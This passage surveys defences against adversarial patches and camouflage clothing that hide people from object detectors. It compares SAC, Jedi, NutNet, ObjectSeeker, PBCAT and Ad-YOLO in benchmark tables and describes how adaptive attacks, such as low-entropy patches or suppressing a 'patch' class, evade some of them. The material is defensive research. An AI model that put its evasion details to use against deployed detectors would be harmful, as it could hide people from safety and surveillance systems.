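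On COCO, the program tries squares of five sizes, from 25 to 125 pixels. It starts with a small γ and raises γ until a square fits. If none fits at the highest setting, the program treats the image as having no patch.

Against adaptive attacks with 100-pixel patches, SAC's network raised mAP from 14.4 to 18.7 percent after its first round of training. The second round raised it to 40.5 percent, and adding shape completion raised it to 44.0 percent. SAC did not lower mAP on normal photographs.

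Liu and colleagues also tested SAC on APRICOT, a collection of printed patches photographed in public places. Without a defence, the detector gave the patch its target label in 11 of 138 photographs (7.97 percent). With SAC, it did so in three (2.17 percent). Liu and colleagues had not trained SAC on the six patches in these photographs, but they had trained it on the collection's other 54.

### Looking for disorder

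Tarchoun, Ben Khalifa and colleagues (2023), in *Jedi*, look for patches by their entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the pixel values in an area are:

H = −Σ_i p_i log₂ p_i

Here p_i is the share of pixels with value i. An area of plain grey has an entropy of 0 bits, one with four equally common values has 2 bits, and one with 256 equally common values has 8 bits. Tarchoun and colleagues found that the average entropy of adversarial patches was at least about 30 percent higher than that of natural images. When they computed a patch starting from a plain image, its entropy quickly rose to nearly that of random noise.

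Jedi slides a small window over the image, computes the entropy at each position and keeps the positions above a threshold:

threshold = μ + (w_tolerance + w_image) · σ

μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of entropy in clean images. The operator chooses w_tolerance according to how many false alarms are acceptable, and w_image adapts the threshold to the current image. If μ is 5 bits, σ is 0.8 and the two weights add up to 1.5, the threshold is 6.2 bits.

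Ordinary edges can also exceed the threshold, but they usually produce scattered spots, which Jedi removes. A small network trained on typical patch shapes then fills in the remaining areas. Finally, Jedi paints over the result with colours from the surrounding pixels. The detector itself doesn't need to change.

Jedi's results depend heavily on the scene. On CASIA's indoor images, a patch cut AP from 91.5 to 39.6 percent, and Jedi restored it to 88.2. On INRIA's outdoor photographs, the patch cut AP from 53.2 to 12.2 percent, and Jedi restored it only to 28.0. Streets and trees have high entropy, as patches do, which makes a patch harder to pick out.

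To build an adaptive attack, Tarchoun and colleagues limited the patch's entropy by repeatedly merging similar colours. The attack's success rate fell from 64 to 8 percent, and they suggest that effective patches may inherently need high entropy. However, they ran this test on an image classifier, not a detector, and their search may have missed better low-entropy patterns.

Clothing is a more serious problem for Jedi. In *PBCAT*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used Jedi to defend Faster R-CNN against AdvCaT, the camouflage clothing with a few fixed colours, and AP for "person" was 0.7 percent. The pattern may have too little entropy for Jedi to find. Even if Jedi found all of it, painting over a T-shirt and trousers would also cover most of the wearer.

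*Saliuitl* (Victorica, 2025) lists fixed thresholds, including entropy thresholds, among the main shortcomings of existing defences. Jedi's threshold adapts to each image, but the operator still has to choose one of its weights in advance.

### Eleven defences under the same conditions

*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* compares 11 defences using 13 attacks and 11 detectors. The researchers computed 94 patches and pasted each into 1,000 photographs from INRIA and COCO, which gave 94,000 images. They tested each patch on the detector they had computed it for.

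The table gives AP for "person" in percent, averaged over the 11 detectors. The last column is the lowest result for any single detector and attack. NAPGuard is a detector trained to find patches, including natural-looking ones. PAD uses a general segmentation model to find areas that don't match their surroundings. NutNet learns to reproduce only normal images and masks the areas it reproduces badly.

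| Defence | No patch | Average with patches | Lowest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.7 | 30.7 | – |
| SAC | 92.7 | 60.9 | 20.6 |
| Jedi | 87.9 | 58.9 | 19.0 |
| Ad-YOLO | 92.7 | 63.1 | 26.6 |
| NAPGuard | 92.7 | 75.9 | 46.9 |
| PAD | 91.4 | 76.1 | 41.0 |
| NutNet | 89.4 | 76.5 | 55.8 |

NutNet defended best against patches, but it lowers AP by about 3 points when there is no attack because it sometimes masks ordinary background. SAC was the fastest, while PAD needs about 30 seconds per image, which is too slow for live video.

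Precise localisation mattered less than one might expect. NAPGuard outlined patches far more accurately than NutNet, yet attacks succeeded less often against NutNet. It also made little difference whether a defence filled the patch with black, grey or surrounding colours.

The researchers then photographed printed patches, which gave 540 frames. Defences that did well on digital images mostly did well on these frames too, but PAD fell behind many others because it often mistook people for patches and erased them.

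### Natural-looking patches and informed attackers

Patches that resemble ordinary pictures get past many defences. The table gives the AP (in percent) for "person" with each of four kinds of patch. NatPatch is the dog picture made with an image generator, and DM-NAP is a similar patch from a newer generator.

| Patch | No defence | SAC | NAPGuard | PAD | NutNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thys and colleagues | 33.9 | 52.4 | 74.4 | 68.4 | 72.3 |
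| T-SEA | 36.6 | 48.8 | 79.2 | 73.6 | 68.0 |
| NatPatch | 73.5 | 73.5 | 81.3 | 83.2 | 80.5 |
| DM-NAP | 71.2 | 71.4 | 74.0 | 84.6 | 81.3 |

SAC does nothing against the two natural-looking patches, but these patches do much less damage to begin with. Against SAC, an attacker would still do better with the conspicuous patch by Thys and colleagues, which leaves AP at 52.4 percent, than with the dog patch, which leaves it at 73.5 percent.

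Earlier work attributed the difficulty of defending against natural-looking patches to their fine detail, which was thought to resemble that of their surroundings. The benchmark showed little difference in fine detail between natural-looking and conspicuous patches. However, the conspicuous patches were statistically similar to one another, while the natural-looking ones differed more from the rest. A defence trained mostly on conspicuous patches therefore has few training examples that resemble a natural-looking patch, such as a picture of a dog. Retraining SAC, Ad-YOLO and NAPGuard on the researchers' more varied images raised AP by about 15 points on average.

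Adaptive attacks got past many of the defences. LGS, an older method, looks for sharp changes between neighbouring pixels, so an attacker can avoid it by making the patch smoother. In the benchmark, SAC was also easy to bypass, although Liu and colleagues had reported only a small loss under their own adaptive attack. The two studies used different patches and detectors, so a defence that survives its inventors' adaptive attack may still fail in another setting.

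PAD held up best, but the researchers attacked it only indirectly. They couldn't get a usable gradient from its segmentation model, so they could only require the patch to blend in with its surroundings. JPEG compression gives no useful gradient either, and it lost most of its effect once Liu and colleagues found a way to approximate one. A similar approximation might work against PAD.

The benchmark rates Jedi as relatively robust because lowering a patch's entropy weakens the patch. Li and colleagues found the same for patches, but not for clothing. In their adaptive test with the patch by Thys and colleagues, Jedi kept a Faster R-CNN's AP at 64.4 percent, compared with 57.1 percent with SAC and 37.3 percent without a defence.

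### A guarantee against one patch

*ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) does not have to recognise the patch. It draws evenly spaced vertical and horizontal lines across the image. For each line, it runs an ordinary detector twice, once with each side of the line blacked out. The benchmark uses 30 lines in each direction, which makes 120 masked images, so the detector has to run 121 times including the original image.

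If a patch lies entirely on one side of a line, blacking out that side removes it. Suppose a pedestrian is 200 pixels high, with a patch on the chest. If a horizontal line runs just below the patch, blacking out everything above the line removes the patch and leaves only the lower 90 pixels of the pedestrian. The attacker can't influence the detector's output for this masked image, so the detector will draw a box there if it can recognise a person from the legs alone.

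The masked images also produce many duplicate boxes, which ObjectSeeker has to remove without giving the attacker a way to delete the good one. It measures overlap by intersection over area (IoA):

IoA(a, b) = area shared by a and b / area of a

ObjectSeeker deletes a box from a masked image only if a box from the original image has the same label and covers more than a fraction τ of the masked-image box. It then groups the remaining boxes and merges each group into one box.

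Suppose the box around the legs is 100 by 90 pixels and τ is 0.6. If no box from the original image covers enough of it, the leg box stays, and it covers 45 percent of the pedestrian. If some "person" box does cover more than 60 percent of it, that box stays instead, and it includes at least 5,400 of the pedestrian's 20,000 pixels. Either way, the output contains a "person" box that covers more than 27 percent of the pedestrian. In general, for a box m from a clean masked image and the true box g, the guaranteed share is

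(τ · area of m − area of m outside g) / area of g

Merging boxes can only enlarge them, so it never reduces this share. The class list helps the defender here because an attacker who adds a "giraffe" box to the original image can't use it to delete the "person" box, which has a different label.

To certify an object, Xiang and colleagues repeat this check for every position where the attacker could place the patch. The object is certified only if, for each position, some masked image gives a good enough box. The check needs the true box, so it can measure robustness on labelled photographs but can't certify a pedestrian seen by a camera in use.

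An earlier defence, DetectorGuard, could certify only about 30 percent of objects in VOC and 10 percent in COCO, even when the patch was far from the object and covered just 1 percent of the image (a 77-pixel square in a 1000 by 600 pixel image). Xiang and colleagues report that ObjectSeeker certifies two to six times as many objects, a gain of roughly 10 to 40 percentage points depending on the test. If the largest gain applied to this easy case, about 30 percent of objects in VOC and half of those in COCO would still have no guarantee. ObjectSeeker lowers the detector's performance on normal images by about 1 percent.

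An object without a certificate may still be hard to hide, so the benchmark also measured ObjectSeeker's ordinary average precision (AP). Against one T-SEA patch, ObjectSeeker raised YOLOv3's AP for "person" from 32.2 to 69.2 percent. NutNet, which has no proof of robustness, raised it to 87.4 percent.

The proof assumes a single patch. Handling more patches requires many more combinations of masks, and computing time grows exponentially, according to the benchmark paper. The proof also assumes that the patch leaves enough of the object visible. Adversarial clothing breaks this assumption because it covers most of the wearer.

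ObjectSeeker's guarantee covers only hiding attacks. The defence keeps every box detected in the original image, so a false stop sign remains in the output. The guaranteed "person" box may also be far too large, since IoA sets no upper limit on its size.

### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training changes the detector's weights. In each round, engineers compute an attack on the current version of the detector, then update the weights so that it gives the right boxes despite the attack:

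min_θ E_x [ max_δ L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

The inner part is a search for the change δ that makes the detector's error L as large as possible. The outer part is a search for weights θ that keep this worst error small on average over the training images x, whose correct boxes and labels are y.

Training on strong patches alone can take a lot of computing time and do little to protect the detector. Liu and colleagues spent about 32 hours on ten graphics cards for each pass through COCO. After ten passes, their detector's mAP was 18.6 percent with 100-pixel patches, only 4 points higher than without this training. Its mAP on normal photographs had dropped from 49.0 to 40.2 percent.

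PBCAT, by Li and colleagues, trains detectors on images that combine patches with faint changes to the whole image. Each labelled object has a 50 percent chance of receiving a patch at a random position near its centre. A fixed position would let the detector learn to infer the box from the patch. For a pedestrian of 100 by 200 pixels, the patch is about 63 pixels wide. PBCAT divides the patch into 64 small squares and keeps the 32 with the largest gradients, where a change affects the error most. On a scale of 0 to 255, pixel values may change by up to 64 in these squares and by up to 4 everywhere else.

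The faint changes are meant to prepare the detector for patterns that cover a whole garment. Doubling the width of the strong patches, which seems a more direct approach, lowered AP under every attack in one test. Li and colleagues suspect that a very large patch destroys too much of the object for the detector to learn from.

The table shows a Faster R-CNN's AP for "person" as a percentage. The patch tests used INRIA, and the clothing tests used a computer-generated person placed in 130 photographs. MTD and AdvOD are earlier training methods that use only faint changes to the whole image.

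| Defence | INRIA, no attack | Patch by Thys and colleagues | Generated person, no attack | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2 | 37.3 | 86.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| SAC | 96.2 | 57.1 | 85.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Jedi | 92.3 | 64.4 | 88.1 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| MTD | 92.3 | 54.6 | 89.4 | 1.4 | 34.5 |
| AdvOD | 95.9 | 56.1 | 92.5 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| PBCAT | 95.4 | 77.6 | 92.5 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

None of the defences without adversarial training, including several that the table omits, kept AP above 6 percent against either kind of clothing. PBCAT kept it above 56 percent against both, and lowered AP on normal INRIA photographs by less than 1 point. Even with PBCAT, AdvTexture reduced the detector's AP by about a third compared with no attack.

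When PBCAT used patches alone, AP was 35.4 percent under the attack by Thys and colleagues, slightly worse than with no defence. Adding the faint changes raised it to 72.8 percent, and choosing squares by gradient raised it to 77.6. PBCAT also helps with the rest of the class list. Averaged over COCO's 80 classes, AP with small patches on the objects was 37.8 percent, compared with 18.4 for ordinary training and 30.7 for AdvOD.

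The benefit of PBCAT varies between detectors. For FCOS, it raised AP only from 53.9 to 58.0 percent under the patch attack, but from 0 to 55.1 percent under AdvTexture. For DN-DETR, a transformer-based detector, it raised AP from 2.4 to 56.3 percent under the patch attack, but only from 0.3 to 16.8 percent under AdvTexture.

PBCAT saves time by computing the gradients for both the weights and the attack in one backward pass. Training a Faster R-CNN with it took 44 hours on eight graphics cards, compared with 34 for AdvOD. PBCAT starts from a backbone that has already been adversarially trained on a large image collection. Li and colleagues had no such backbone for YOLO, so they did not test that family of detectors, which its maker says is the one industry uses most.

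To test the trained detector on physical clothing, Li and colleagues ran it on four existing videos of people wearing AdvTexture and AdvCaT patterns. They report that it detected the wearers in most frames but give no rate. All the other results come from digital attacks. They argue that printing usually weakens a pattern, so real clothes should be easier to resist.

### Adding "patch" to the class list

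Another defence, Ad-YOLO (2021), adds a "patch" class to YOLOv2 so that the detector can report both a person and the adversarial patch they carry. This adds very little computing time. The detector could still alert a guard to the patch even if the "person" box disappears.

Like any other class, the new label covers only what resembles its training examples. A detector that has learned "patch" from colourful squares may treat a patterned shirt as background, just as a COCO detector treats a pram. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* tested this with Wu and colleagues' patch and Xu and colleagues' T-shirt, neither of which appeared in the training images. To compare Ad-YOLO fairly with other defences, the researchers blacked out the areas inside its "patch" boxes. The table gives AP for "person", in percent, before and after they retrained three defences on the benchmark's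 own images.

| Defence | Wu and colleagues, before | After | Xu and colleagues, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 4.2 | 71.3 | 34.3 | 64.5 |
| Ad-YOLO | 18.3 | 22.4 | 8.2 | 37.5 |
| NAPGuard | 52.2 | 73.2 | 50.2 | 70.9 |

More varied training examples helped all three, but they helped Ad-YOLO far less than the others on the patch by Wu and colleagues. The choice of examples also matters. When the researchers retrained NAPGuard on APRICOT's 60 patches instead, its AP on the same patch fell from 52.2 to 43.9 percent.

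Ad-YOLO also does little against patches designed to create a false person. A "person" box on such a patch counts as a hit here, so a higher AP means a stronger attack. On YOLOv2, AP was 35.4 percent without a defence and 35.1 percent with Ad-YOLO, because the detector still labelled the patches "person" instead of "patch". PAD and NutNet, which erase the suspicious area whatever its label, cut AP to zero.

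An attacker who knows about the extra "patch" class can lower its score along with the score for "person". When Li and colleagues rebuilt Ad-YOLO on Faster R-CNN and attacked it adaptively, AP for "person" was 39.0 percent, compared with 37.3 percent without a defence. This AP doesn't count correct "patch" boxes, so it doesn't measure any value they would have as a warning.

### Comparing objects and frames

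An operator can check whether the detector's output makes sense instead of looking for the pattern. One such check rejects labels that never appear together in the training data, but it stopped few informed mislabelling attacks in the tests by Cai and colleagues.

This check cannot detect a hiding attack. If every pair of labels in an image is plausible, removing one label leaves only pairs that were already plausible. A street with two cars and a pedestrian passes the check, and it still passes if an attack hides the pedestrian.

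According to Liu and colleagues, DetectorGuard raises an alert when it finds signs of an object that match none of the detector's boxes. This can reveal a missed pedestrian, but it doesn't restore the box. A guard could then check the video, but a car would have to decide whether to brake without knowing what was there.

Comparing frames can reveal an attack that works only some of the time. Suppose a detector finds a person in ten consecutive frames and then loses them in the middle of an empty square. Since people don't normally disappear like this, the software can keep the box for a moment or alert a guard. The cars that kept detected traffic signs in memory after the signs were gone had a simple form of this protection.

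Comparing detections across video frames doesn't work against an adversarial shirt that hides its wearer in every frame, because there are no detections of the wearer to compare. It can also cause more false alarms, because people also disappear from view when they pass behind vans and pillars.
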